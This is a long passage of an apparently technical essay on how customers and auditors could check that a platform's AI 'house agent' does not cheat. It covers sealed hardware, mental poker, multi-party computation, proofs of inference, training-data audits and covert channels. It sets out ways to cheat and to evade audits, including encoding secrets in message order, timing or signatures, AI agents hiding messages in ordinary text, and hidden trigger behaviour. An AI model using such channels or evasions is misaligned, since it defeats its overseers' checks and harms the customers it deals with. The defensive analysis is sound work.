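In ordinary cloud computing, these physical attacks are serious but hard to carry out. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist them better because somebody has to install the attack device. But an operator that runs its dealer in its own server room controls the guards and can open the machine whenever it likes. Physical protection therefore depends on the company that customers distrust.

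The cost would not deter it either. In the $50 bet example on the first pages, seeing the opponent's cards was worth an extra $35 a hand, so a $1,000 device would pay for itself after 29 such hands.

Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote their assessment two months before TEE.fail became public. They considered physical attacks on Meta's system unlikely because they required access, special tools and expertise. They also assumed that the system would check each chip's identity to ensure that only Meta's machines took part. This is a sensible way to keep outsiders away from WhatsApp messages, but it would not stop a poker site's operator from physically opening its own machines.

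A better list would contain machines housed by someone other than the operator. The operator could rent sealed servers from a large cloud company, which would confirm each chip's identity and keep the operator's staff out of the building. The operator would then need the cloud company's help to attack the hardware. Customers would still have to trust the cloud company, which the operator pays. Bakos Lang and colleagues make a similar point about Meta's system, in which Cloudflare and another outside firm are under contract to Meta and would mainly risk their reputations if they helped it cheat.

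Apple separated these roles when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in June 2026. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple approves the software, Google houses the machines, and a public ledger will list every machine. For components that could leak users' data, attestation must rely on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer. Requiring two manufacturers makes forgery harder, but the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD servers, so one determined owner of the machines might defeat both manufacturers' protections.

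Apple assumes that an attacker may get physical access to the servers in its own data centres. It photographs each server's components before sealing it, has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival, and routes requests randomly so that nobody can steer a chosen person's data to a compromised machine. Random routing would help less in poker, because a house agent can profit from any opponent. An operator that had opened one of its 50 dealer machines would see the cards at about 2% of its tables, and could profit just by having its agents play there more often.

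Renting a sealed machine helps against the attacks of 2026, because the company that rents it is not its host. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reported that AMD had released updates against the Fabricked attack, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed to AMD in August 2025. Players' software would have to refuse any server without the updates.

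An attestation report showing that a chip is fully up to date may not be enough for AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the secret from which a Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could sign a report falsely claiming that the chip is up to date, so players may be safest rejecting Milan processors altogether.

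## Can cryptography keep the secrets from the operator itself?

Sealed hardware still puts every card in one machine, so players have to trust whoever built it and whoever houses it. Some cryptographic methods instead split the secrets among the participants, so the operator never holds them all. Gambling sites already advertise a much weaker method as "provably fair".

### Provably fair games

A "provably fair" game lets players check afterwards that the operator did not change the outcome during play. The 2026 draft of GLI-19, from Gaming Laboratories International, sets rules for such games. Before accepting a bet, the platform generates a secret random number, called the server seed, and publishes its hash. The player's device supplies another number, the client seed, and a public formula combines the two to produce the outcome. After the game, the platform reveals the server seed so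 the player can check it against the published hash and recompute the result.

The operator chooses the server seed without knowing the client's and cannot change it after publishing the hash, so it has no control over the deck in a two-player game. But as soon as it has both seeds it can compute the whole deck, while the players have to wait until the end. This does no harm in roulette, where the operator makes no decisions after the bet. A house agent at a poker table makes several, and it could learn as much from the seeds as from the card database. The draft requires the server seed to stay confidential until the reveal, but the platform's own server generates it.

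A house agent can undermine the shuffle. Suppose six players each contribute a client seed and the house agent sends its seed last. The operator knows the server seed and the other five client seeds, so it can try different values for the agent's seed until the agent receives two aces. The chance is 1 in 221 per attempt, so the search would take a fraction of a second. Players can prevent this by having everyone commit to a seed before anyone reveals one, but the operator could still read the deck once it had all the seeds.

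### Dealing cards without a dealer

*Mental Poker* (Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, 1979) describes how two people who distrust each other could play poker over the telephone. The method uses encryption in which two layers on the same card can be removed in either order.

The paper credits the computer scientist Michael Rabin with an analogy that uses padlocked boxes. Bob puts each of the 52 cards in an identical box, locks every box with his own padlock, shuffles them and sends them to Alice. She picks five boxes at random and returns them to Bob, who opens them to see his hand. She then picks five more, adds her own padlock to each and sends them to Bob. He removes his padlocks but cannot open the boxes, because hers are still on. He returns them, and she opens them to see her hand.

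To lock a card, a player raises the number that stands for it to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime. If the prime is 23 and the card's number is 2, Alice can lock with the power 3 and unlock with 15, while Bob can lock with 5 and unlock with 9. Each pair works because its product, 45, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 22, one less than the prime.

| Step | Calculation | Remainder after division by 23 |
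|---|---|---|
| Bob locks the card | 2⁵ = 32 | 9 |
| Alice adds her lock | 9³ = 729 | 16 |
| Bob removes his lock | 16⁹ | 8 |
| Alice removes her lock | 8¹⁵ | 2 |

If Alice had locked the card first, it would have become 8, and Bob's lock would still have brought it to 16. Each player can therefore remove their own lock without waiting for the other. A real game needs a prime hundreds of digits long, because with 23 there are only ten possible keys and a cheat could try them all.

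At a six-player table, the players, including the house agent, could take turns adding a lock to the deck and shuffling it. To deal a hole card to a customer, the other five players remove their locks from it and the customer removes the last one. All six remove their locks from a shared card. The operator relays the messages but cannot read them, and its agent sees only what the rules allow. Each player's software must also refuse to unlock cards out of turn. Otherwise, the house agent could request an opponent's card by claiming it as its own.

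Shamir and colleagues left readers to work out the details for more than two players. Bárány and Füredi's *Mental Poker with Three or More Players* (1983) gives a different method that lets players draw more cards during the game without learning anything about the other hands or the remaining deck.

Players also need to know that nobody added a fifth ace to the deck. In the original scheme, both players reveal their keys at the end of the game and check every step. This exposes folded hands, which poker players normally keep private. A house agent's owner would also want to hide them from regular opponents. The players could let an auditor check the game instead, but they would have to trust the auditor with their folded hands.

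### A proof of impossibility, and two leaks

The 1979 paper also proves that players cannot deal cards fairly by exchanging messages. Suppose Alice and Bob each draw one card from a deck of three. If their messages are consistent with only one card for Alice, Bob can work out which it is by testing every computation she could have made. The messages must therefore be consistent with at least two cards for Alice and, by the same argument, at least two for Bob. With only three cards in the deck, the two sets of possible cards must overlap, so both players might have drawn the same card.

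The method works in practice because Bob doesn't have time to test every computation. The messages determine Alice's hand, but Bob would have to break the encryption to find it. An operator that stored the encrypted messages could read old hands if somebody broke the encryption years later. That would be too late to cheat in those games, but the hands might still reveal how a regular customer plays.

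The computer scientist Richard Lipton found that the original scheme also leaked information. Some numbers are the remainder when a square is divided by 23, and others are not. For example, 2 is in the first group because 5² = 25 leaves 2, but 5 is in the second because no square leaves 5. Locking never moves a card from one group to the other. Bob's lock turns 2 into 9, which is also in the first group, and 5 into 20, which is also in the second. A cheat could easily test which group a locked card belongs to, and if the deck contained 26 cards from each group, could rule out half the deck for every locked card.

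In *Cheating at Mental Poker*, Coppersmith extended this trick to finer groups. He calculated that about 87% of randomly chosen primes would allow it, and that a cheat could then expect to identify at least nine cards. To prevent this, he proposed that players choose a prime equal to twice another prime plus one, such as 23 = 2 × 11 + 1, which leaves only the two groups above, and then add digits to each card's number until it falls in the group of squares.

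He also found a way to cheat using multiplication. Suppose three cards have the numbers 2, 3 and 6, which become 9, 13 and 2 under Bob's lock. 9 × 13 is 117, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the locked cards still show that the first two multiply to give the third. A player allowed to choose the supposedly random digits in each card's number could build such relationships into the whole deck. After a few thousand multiplications, that player would know the position of every card. To prevent this, nobody should choose the digits for an opponent's game.

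Coppersmith called the protocol "fairly fragile" because seemingly harmless changes could allow cheating. He thought a more complicated scheme by Goldwasser and Micali (1982) was more secure. Their encryption is designed to reveal nothing about the original message. A poker site should use a modern scheme of that kind that specialists have reviewed, rather than the arithmetic above.

### Computing a result from split secrets

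Mental poker is a special case of multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In an auction, each bidder can split a bid into random-looking shares and send one share to each of several computers.

Suppose three computers are adding up bids, and all arithmetic keeps only the last four digits. One bidder splits $740 into three shares, 5,213, 8,904 and 6,623, which add up to 20,740. Another splits $820 into 1,377, 2,046 and 7,397, which add up to 10,820. Each computer receives one share of each bid and adds them, giving 6,590, 950 and 4,020. These add up to 11,560, so the bids total $1,560. No computer has seen either bid, and even two computers together could not work out a bid from their shares.

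Danish farmers used a system based on this idea in January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. About 1,200 of them submitted bids stating how much they would buy or sell at each possible price. Denmark had only one beet processor, Danisco, and farmers did not want it to see bids that might reveal their costs, because they also had to negotiate with it. Three computers, run by Danisco, the growers' association and a research project, calculated the price at which supply matched demand. No individual bid would be exposed unless two of the three operators pooled their data.

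A marketplace with a house agent could copy this arrangement. The operator could run one of the computers, as Danisco did, if an organisation with opposing interests ran another. The arrangement gives no protection if the operator secretly controls two of the computers.

Adding shares takes little work, but comparing two bids requires the computers to exchange messages. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that communication makes up much of the overhead when several parties jointly run a language model. An auction needs far less work than that because only the comparison of bids has to be secret. The house agent's model can run normally, since it uses only information the agent is allowed to see.

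J.P. Morgan operates Prime Match, which matches clients who want to buy a share with clients who want to sell it. The bank can also trade from its own holdings, and when it does, Prime Match uses multi-party computation to compare the two encrypted orders and reveal only the smaller quantity. If the bank wants to sell 30,000 shares and a client wants to buy 50,000, they match 30,000, and the bank learns only that the client wanted at least that many. If there is no match, the bank learns nothing about the order's size.

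The result can still reveal a secret. If the bank wanted to sell 80,000 shares, the smaller quantity would be the client's 50,000, and the bank would learn the client's whole order. A dishonest operator could enter very large fake orders to learn every client's position. The natural defence is to make matches binding, so that anyone who enters a fake order risks having to trade on it.

### Auctions where the operator gains nothing by cheating

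A well-chosen auction format may remove the incentive to cheat without much cryptography. The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li study an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot earn more by breaking the rules in ways that no bidder would notice.

A sealed second-price auction is not credible. When the top bids are $1,000 and $740, the auctioneer can tell the winner that the second bid was $999, and the winner cannot detect the lie. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays their own bid, which the auctioneer cannot inflate. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, is also credible if it starts from a suitable reserve price.

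| Format | A single sealed round | Bidding true value is best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending, with the best reserve price | no | yes | yes |

Akbarpour and Li prove, under standard assumptions about bidders, that no revenue-maximising auction has all three properties. The ascending auction is the surprising case, because the auctioneer could easily invent a rival bidder. But the fake rival might drive away the real bidder. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, so the best reserve price is $500, and only one bidder remains at $600. The auctioneer can sell now for $600, or use a fake rival to raise the price to $700. The remaining bidder's value lies between $600 and $1,000, so there is a 75% chance that they will pay $700. Cheating would bring in 0.75 × $700 = $525 on average,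 which is less than the $600 from selling now.

Without a reserve price, cheating could be profitable. The second-last bidder might drop out at $200, and a fake rival could then push the price to $500. The remaining bidder would pay that with probability 500/800, so average revenue would be about $313.

These results concern an auctioneer that wants the highest revenue, whereas a house agent may want the item. In a first-price auction, an operator that can see a $740 bid can have its agent offer $741. An ascending auction avoids this because bidders never submit their limits, so the server has no limits to leak. But bidders lose this protection if they store a maximum price on the site so it can bid for them.

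A first-price auction can keep bids from the operator until the deadline if every bidder, including the house agent, publishes a commitment and reveals the bid afterwards. But bidders can refuse to reveal. The operator could commit to bids of $700 and $800 under two names, wait until the best rival reveals $650, then reveal only the $700 bid and save $100. The site could require a deposit with each commitment and keep it if the bidder does not reveal. The deposit would have to exceed whatever a bidder could save by not revealing.

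### Proving what the model computed

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the house agent's action came from its committed weights and declared inputs, without revealing the weights. This would do the same job as replay, but the checker would not need the model or have to allow for rounding errors. The proof would keep the operator's secrets from the checker, but the operator would still hold its customers' secrets. The proof also could not stop the operator from reading a card, and it could not show where a declared input came from.

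Proof systems save the checker work by testing calculations at random points. For example, to check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, the checker can multiply a random list of numbers by the second table and then the first, and compare the result with the same list multiplied by the claimed product. If any entry in the claimed product is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. This takes much less arithmetic than computing the product again. Running a language model consists largely of computing such products, so a more elaborate version of this test can cover most of the computation.

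Until recently, the proofs took a lot of computation, even for small models. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a 2025 preprint gave a figure of 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights on one processor core, without describing its experimental setup. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a faster method for models the size of GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion weights. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed another system, DeepProve, on GPT-2 with only 16 tokens of text. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights.

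Two systems released in November 2026 work with much larger models. FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators, proves replies from a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. It processes about 110 tokens a second on one chip (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves every token of a reply from a model with 32 billion weights.

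| System | Weights in the model | Text proved | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | one inference | about 22 seconds | CPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | 32 CPU threads |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | one inference | 388 seconds | not stated |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds on average | one H100 GPU |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

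The rows are not directly comparable because the systems differ in hardware and in what they prove. The newest proofs still take far more computation than the work they check. FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own model needs for the same tokens.

Neither system suits a house agent yet. FlashProve hides the weights but does not cover random sampling, which a poker agent needs. A checker also needs the prompt, which contains the house agent's own hole cards. Sable covers sampling, and its seed depends on a number from the client, so the operator could not keep trying seeds until the agent folded. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. At two decisions per hand, a house agent could produce that many proofs in fewer than 10,000 hands.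 He recommends Sable for open models and for auditors.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. On one test, Sable's version chose the same next token as the ordinary model 86.3% of the time. This difference would be a problem for a company selling access to the ordinary model, but a platform operator can use the whole-number version as its agent.

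Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such proofs do not cover models as companies run them, and proposes checking random samples of the ordinary computation instead. His default settings would accept a reply even if the provider had replaced just under half of its tokens. They are meant to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, which changes most of the computation. This tolerance would be far too loose for poker, where a dishonest house agent might need to change only one token, from "call" to "fold".

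Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. If a house agent made two decisions of that size per hand, proving them all would cost $12.80 per 100 hands, which is more than the $10 a strong professional wins over 100 hands at a table with a $2 big blind. Proving a random sample of 300 decisions would cost about $19 in total, so sampling makes sense here, as it does with replay.

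### Collusion, dropouts and hosted agents

Mental poker and multi-party computation cannot stop participants from sharing what they legitimately know. Suppose a house agent needs one more heart to complete a flush, with one shared card still to come. It has seen six cards, four of them hearts, so 9 of the 46 unseen cards would help, or 19.6%. If the operator also controls two other accounts at the table and their four cards are all hearts, only 5 of the remaining 42 cards would help, or 11.9%. Without breaking any encryption, the agent can then fold a hand that an honest player might reasonably continue.

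If one of six players disconnects, nobody else can remove that player's locks, so the next shared card stays unreadable. A house agent that expects to lose could disconnect on purpose. The simplest rule is that a player who leaves forfeits the pot, but this also punishes honest customers with bad connections.

The players could instead split each key into shares so that any four of the six can remove a missing player's lock. The game could then continue after two players left, but any four colluding players could read the whole deck. Requiring five would make collusion harder but allow only one dropout.

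This protection depends on customers keeping their own keys. A language model cannot reliably do the cryptographic arithmetic itself, so a customer's poker agent would use a small helper program to hold the keys and decrypt its cards. If the customer runs that program on their own computer, the operator sees only encrypted cards. If the operator hosts the agent outside sealed hardware, the keys are in the operator's memory, and it can read that customer's cards.

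Even when customers run the agent themselves, an update to a helper program supplied by the operator could secretly send their keys to the operator's server. Customers should use a helper program from someone else, or one whose code independent reviewers have checked and whose hash customers can compare with the reviewed version's before each session.

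## Could the agent have learned the secrets in training or kept them in memory?

Sealed hardware and split secrets can keep the current game's cards away from a house agent, but neither removes what the agent already knows. The operator may have trained the model on stored hands, bids or chats from the same customers, or the agent may keep notes on those customers between sessions. Either way, the agent can use customers' private data without receiving any of it during play.

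### Old secrets and current ones

An agent that remembers a customer's cards from last month can learn how that customer plays and use this tonight, even if it cannot see the customer's current cards. In the earlier example of a $50 bet into a $100 pot, calling is profitable if the opponent bluffs more than 25% of the time. Suppose half the customers bluff 10% of the time in this spot and the other half 50%. An agent that knows only the 30% average always calls and earns an average of $10 a hand. An agent that knows which kind of customer it faces folds against the first kind and earns $50 a hand against the second, so it averages $25. An agent that could see the customer's current cards would average $45.

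A patient opponent can learn some of this at the table. But players who bluff successfully rarely show their cards, and only the operator has a record of those hands.

Some stored secrets are still current. A seller may keep the same reserve price for a year, and a budget that a shopper mentioned in March may still apply in April. An operator's promise to keep secrets from its agent should cover earlier games as well as the current hand, because old habits and old secrets can still matter.

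Few rules stop an operator from training on what it has stored. Ontario's ban on access to players' cards covers only games in progress, and a sentence in the site's terms might count as disclosure under the July 2026 draft of GLI-19. A term that let the site use hand records "to improve our services" would arguably cover training a stronger house bot. Amazon's promise to the European Commission and Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act are stricter, but they protect businesses that sell on a platform, not players.

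### Can a customer tell whether the model trained on their records?

A membership inference attack tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how the first model's predictions on its training data differed from its predictions on other data. They tested the attack on classifiers built with commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's, and one of their datasets held hospital discharge records. Attacks on language models usually rely on loss, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is under the model and tends to be lower for text from the training data.

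Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a model's low loss on a record cannot support an accusation that the model was trained on it. The accuser has to show that a model trained without the record would rarely have behaved the same way. That would mean retraining the model without the record, but an outsider does not know the rest of the training data and could not pay for the computation.

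The usual substitute is to compare the record with others created after the model's cut-off date, when the developer says it stopped collecting data. But later records differ in other ways. News articles mention later events, and poker hands from June may come from a different mix of players than hands from March, so a model might predict one group better without having trained on either. Choosing records from just before and just after the date reduces this problem, but the test then doesn't cover older records. The developer may also have collected the records long before the date, or updated the model without changing the announced date.

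Another approach compares a published text with alternatives its author could equally well have published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data included reviews and fan pages. Similarly, if a poker player posted hands on a forum, a model could favor the real hands without having been trained on the platform's records.

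Membership tests can also mistake similar records for training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) considered an auditor trying to convince a judge that a company had trained on sensitive data. The tests often flagged records that only resembled the training data, so the company could easily discredit the auditor. They concluded that the tests can identify a group of records the model has memorised, but not which of those records it trained on. On a poker site, even evidence about the group would matter, because training on anyone's folded cards might break the operator's promise. But the operator could reply that it had trained on similar simulated hands.

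Later work gives little reason to expect better results from ordinary records. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that standard membership tests found no meaningful signal when each record appeared only a few times in the training data, and a customer's hand would usually appear once.

### Planting a random record

Zhang and colleagues show that a customer can get sound evidence by planting a random record, or canary. The customer writes a list of 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and puts it somewhere the operator will store it, such as a chat message. After the operator trains a new version of the agent, an auditor measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

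If the model did not train on the planted string, the customer's choice had no effect on the model, and each string was equally likely to be the planted one. The chance that the planted string ranks first is then 1 in 1,000. With N strings, the chance that it ranks among the first k is at most k/N. This holds however the model behaves, because the customer picked the planted string at random.

The customer has to draw the string uniformly at random from the list of 1,000, and the string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. The customer should also publish a commitment to the list and the chosen string beforehand, because a dishonest customer could otherwise plant all 1,000 strings and claim to have chosen whichever ranked first. Opponents at a poker table see only a house agent's bets, so the auditor needs access to the model to measure its loss on each string.

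The shuffle allows a similar test without planting anything. Suppose a customer folds an ace and a seven of different suits before any shared cards appear. Players treat all 12 suit combinations of that hand alike, so the betting gives almost no clue to which one the customer held. An auditor could give the house agent's language model the record of the hand without the customer's cards and ask which combination is most likely. The auditor would use hands in which the agent held no ace or seven, since its cards would rule out some combinations. A model that never trained on the folded cards should be right about 100 times in 1,200, with a standard deviation of about 10. If it were right 150 times, that would be strong evidence that the operator had trained it on unrevealed cards.

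### Why finding nothing proves little

A model can train on a record and show no sign of it. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) measured this in image classifiers, using a test that wrongly flagged 5% of the images a model had not trained on.

| Type of image in the training data | Share the test flagged, CIFAR-10 dataset | Share the test flagged, CIFAR-100 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5% | 6% |
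| Images with deliberately wrong labels | 22% | 33% |
| The paper's specially designed images | 31% | 35% |

The results for ordinary images are about what random guessing would give, and the test missed about two-thirds of even the specially designed ones.

Planting more records makes the test more likely to detect training. If a planted string had a 10% chance of ranking first after training, a test with one string would miss the training 90% of the time. With 30 strings in different accounts, the chance that none ranked first would fall to about 4%, but the chance that at least one ranked first by luck would rise to about 3%.

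An operator that recognises planted records, or canaries, can delete them before training. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) considers this risk for models trained on DNA. Its canaries were 64 letters long and the real sequences 256, so an operator could have filtered them out by length alone. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) instead used a language model to write unique canaries that resembled the real training data, which was emails from the energy company Enron. A poker customer could similarly have a model write 1,000 ordinary-looking chat messages and post one at random. The same paper recommends planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, since that is the model whose privacy matters.

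But even a perfect test for memorised records could miss the training that matters most to a poker player. A model trained on 10,000 hands can learn that a customer rarely bluffs, even if it memorises none of the suits. The operator could also calculate the customer's bluffing rate and train the agent on that one number.

### Notes and memory resets

An agent's memory is easier to check than its weights because it is usually text that an auditor can read. The operator can also reset the memory before each session and log the blank memory as a declared input. Replay would then show whether the agent's decisions were consistent with starting from a blank memory.

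A memory reset has to clear every place where the agent's notes may be stored, including summaries of old conversations and any customer profile database that its tools can search. It does not change the model's weights, so if the operator trains the next version on those notes, a reset cannot remove what that version learned from them.

An auditor could test whether a reset clears an agent's memory by planting a string in one session, letting the operator reset the agent, and asking about the string in the next session. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes similar tests for leaks of private examples from a model's context, the text it is currently processing. The tester planted 64 random hexadecimal digits, a run of 16 rare word fragments, or a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west," then asked the model whether that exact text was present.

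If the agent correctly picks the planted string from a long list, the reset has failed. If it can't, it may still have kept a summary such as "gets nervous above $200" without the exact string. Reading the agent's stored notes is therefore a better check, provided the auditor can find them all.

A full reset also puts the house agent at a disadvantage, since its human opponents remember how it plays. A fairer rule might let the agent keep notes on what it saw from its own seat, but only if the auditor can trace each note to a logged hand.

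### Proving what went into the training

An auditor can ask the operator to prove which data it used, instead of looking for traces of forbidden data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give the auditor a transcript containing the training data in order, the code, and copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. The auditor can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training on the next batch of data, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The match is never exact, because hardware adds small variations.

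Repeating all the training would take too much computing for a large model, so the paper adds a test that needs less. Models temporarily overfit to data they have just trained on, so their loss on each batch should drop most at the checkpoint right after training on that batch. If the developer had skipped much of a batch, the drop would be smaller. The developer also has to fix the random starting weights and the data order in a way it cannot manipulate, or it could search for a harmless dataset that appears to lead to the same final weights. The checks can use as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original training.

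Choi and colleagues say their checks are not provably robust and will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few records. The method also requires the auditor to see the training data and the weights.

For a house agent, the main worry is training data that the operator leaves out of the transcript. The overfitting test can show that the model trained on the declared hands, but not that it trained on nothing else. Repeating the training could expose extra data, but only in the parts the auditor repeats. If the operator added customers' folded hands in 5 of 1,000 segments and the auditor repeated 20 at random, the auditor would have about a 10% chance of picking an affected segment.

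The operator could also have done the forbidden training before the transcript begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a similar case, in which a developer trains on its own private data and then on an approved dataset. It proposes checking the full sequence of checkpoints, but notes that checking every step means repeating the training and that developers may not want to reveal their checkpoints.

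The operator of a house agent can make its training much easier to audit by starting from a public model whose hash anyone can check and adding only a short period of training on declared data. The auditor may then be able to repeat all of the added training. The operator could also train inside sealed hardware, which would sign hashes of the data and the resulting weights. Someone would still have to check that the data contained no folded cards.

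The simplest evidence is a commitment to the agent's weights made before the secrets existed. If an operator published the hash of its agent's weights on 1 March, those weights cannot contain any hand dealt after that date. This evidence does not depend on the developer's word, as a stated training cut-off date does. The operator still has to show that it runs the committed weights, and it must publish a new hash whenever it improves the agent. Hands dealt before 1 March could still be in the weights, unless the site opened after that date.

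### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows how hard it is to check a company's promise not to train on data it already has. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that Epoch's contract had kept Epoch from disclosing this earlier.

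OpenAI owned the 300 FrontierMath problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The main assurance that OpenAI would not train on them was a verbal agreement. In the discussion under the online post that started the dispute, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one contributor to the benchmark asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept the agreement.

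Other commenters objected that OpenAI could use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which might raise its score without training on them. A poker operator could do the same by testing several versions of its agent on customers' stored hands and keeping the most profitable one. A promise not to train would not cover this, and a complete training transcript would not reveal it.

OpenAI ran the o3 evaluation itself. The held-out set was supposed to provide an independent check, but it was not ready when OpenAI announced the score. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the result, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

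Epoch AI later compared newer OpenAI models on the two sets of problems. The figures come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
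| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch saw no evidence in the GPT-5.2 Pro results that the model had over-fitted to the problems OpenAI held, and it found neither GPT-5.4 Pro difference statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the test is weak. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, a gap has to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant, so it could easily miss a real advantage of 10 points. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier than the others, since both models did much better on them. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide an advantage from having seen the other problems.

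A poker site could run a stronger version of this test by choosing the held-out records at random before any training. A sealed dealer could release folded hands to the operator for a random half of the customers and withhold them for the rest. If the house agent then won significantly more from the customers whose hands were released, it must have learned from those hands. Detecting an advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would take roughly 630,000 hands against each group. The comparison would miss any general skill the agent gained from the released hands, because that skill would help it equally against both groups.

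## Which channels remain after every check?

Suppose a poker operator seals its house agent, commits to the agent's weights before the site opens, and lets an auditor replay any decision. Suppose also that nobody breaks the sealed hardware and that the weights hold no secrets from training. The operator can still cheat by hiding information in messages the agent is allowed to receive, running more agents under strangers' names, choosing who plays whom, or training the agent to respond to a trigger that no inspection of its weights will find.

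### Secrets inside permitted messages

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from sending that data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. The owner has to receive a bill, and the program could hide data in the amount. A bill between $10.00 and $10.99 can take 100 values, enough to encode six bits, or the answers to six yes-or-no questions. The program could also vary its load on the computer, which another of the owner's programs could detect as changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of path, which was not built to carry information, a covert channel.

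The order of items in a house agent's feed can also carry hidden information. When a marketplace search finds ten equally suitable restaurants, the server can list them in 3,628,800 different orders. Its choice of order can therefore encode more than 21 bits, and a shopper's budget in whole dollars up to $1,000 takes only ten. The agent is allowed to see every restaurant on the list, and a replay will pass because the order is one of the declared inputs.

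Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into such channels. For example, the customer could compute the bill from published prices and reject any other amount. A platform can use public rules for the same purpose. The server could list restaurants alphabetically, describe each bet in fixed wording and release messages only at fixed times. If a poker server released actions every two seconds, each would wait about one second on average, so a hand with 12 actions would take about 12 seconds longer than the 45 to 60 seconds it takes now.

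Random network delays do not close a timing channel. Lampson pointed out that a sender can encode information so that it gets through reliably, though perhaps slowly, as long as the sender has some effect on the system, however small. A channel that carried a hundredth of a bit per message would need 1,000 messages to reveal a ten-bit budget. That is too slow to leak hole cards, but fast enough to leak a reserve price that a seller keeps for a year.

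Digital signatures can also carry secrets. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States considered in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that such signatures could contain hidden messages, and he called this a subliminal channel. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo. The plan was never used, and Simmons attributed this to its cost, according to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018).

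A sender can hide information in the bits that prove a message is genuine, but this leaves fewer bits to protect against forgery. If a message carries 100 bits of authentication and the sender hides 20 bits in them, 80 remain for that purpose. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that detecting this hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. Desmedt's *Subliminal-free Authentication and Signature* proposes signatures that provably have no such channel. An operator can also use a separate program to check each signature and pass only the plain game state to its agent.

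All these channels need a sender that knows the secret. If the cards are inside a sealed dealer, the operator's other servers have no secret to signal, and reviewers can focus on how the dealer program times, orders and signs its messages. AI agents may also be able to hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, and rules for the server's messages would not prevent this.

### Is it enough to limit the rate?

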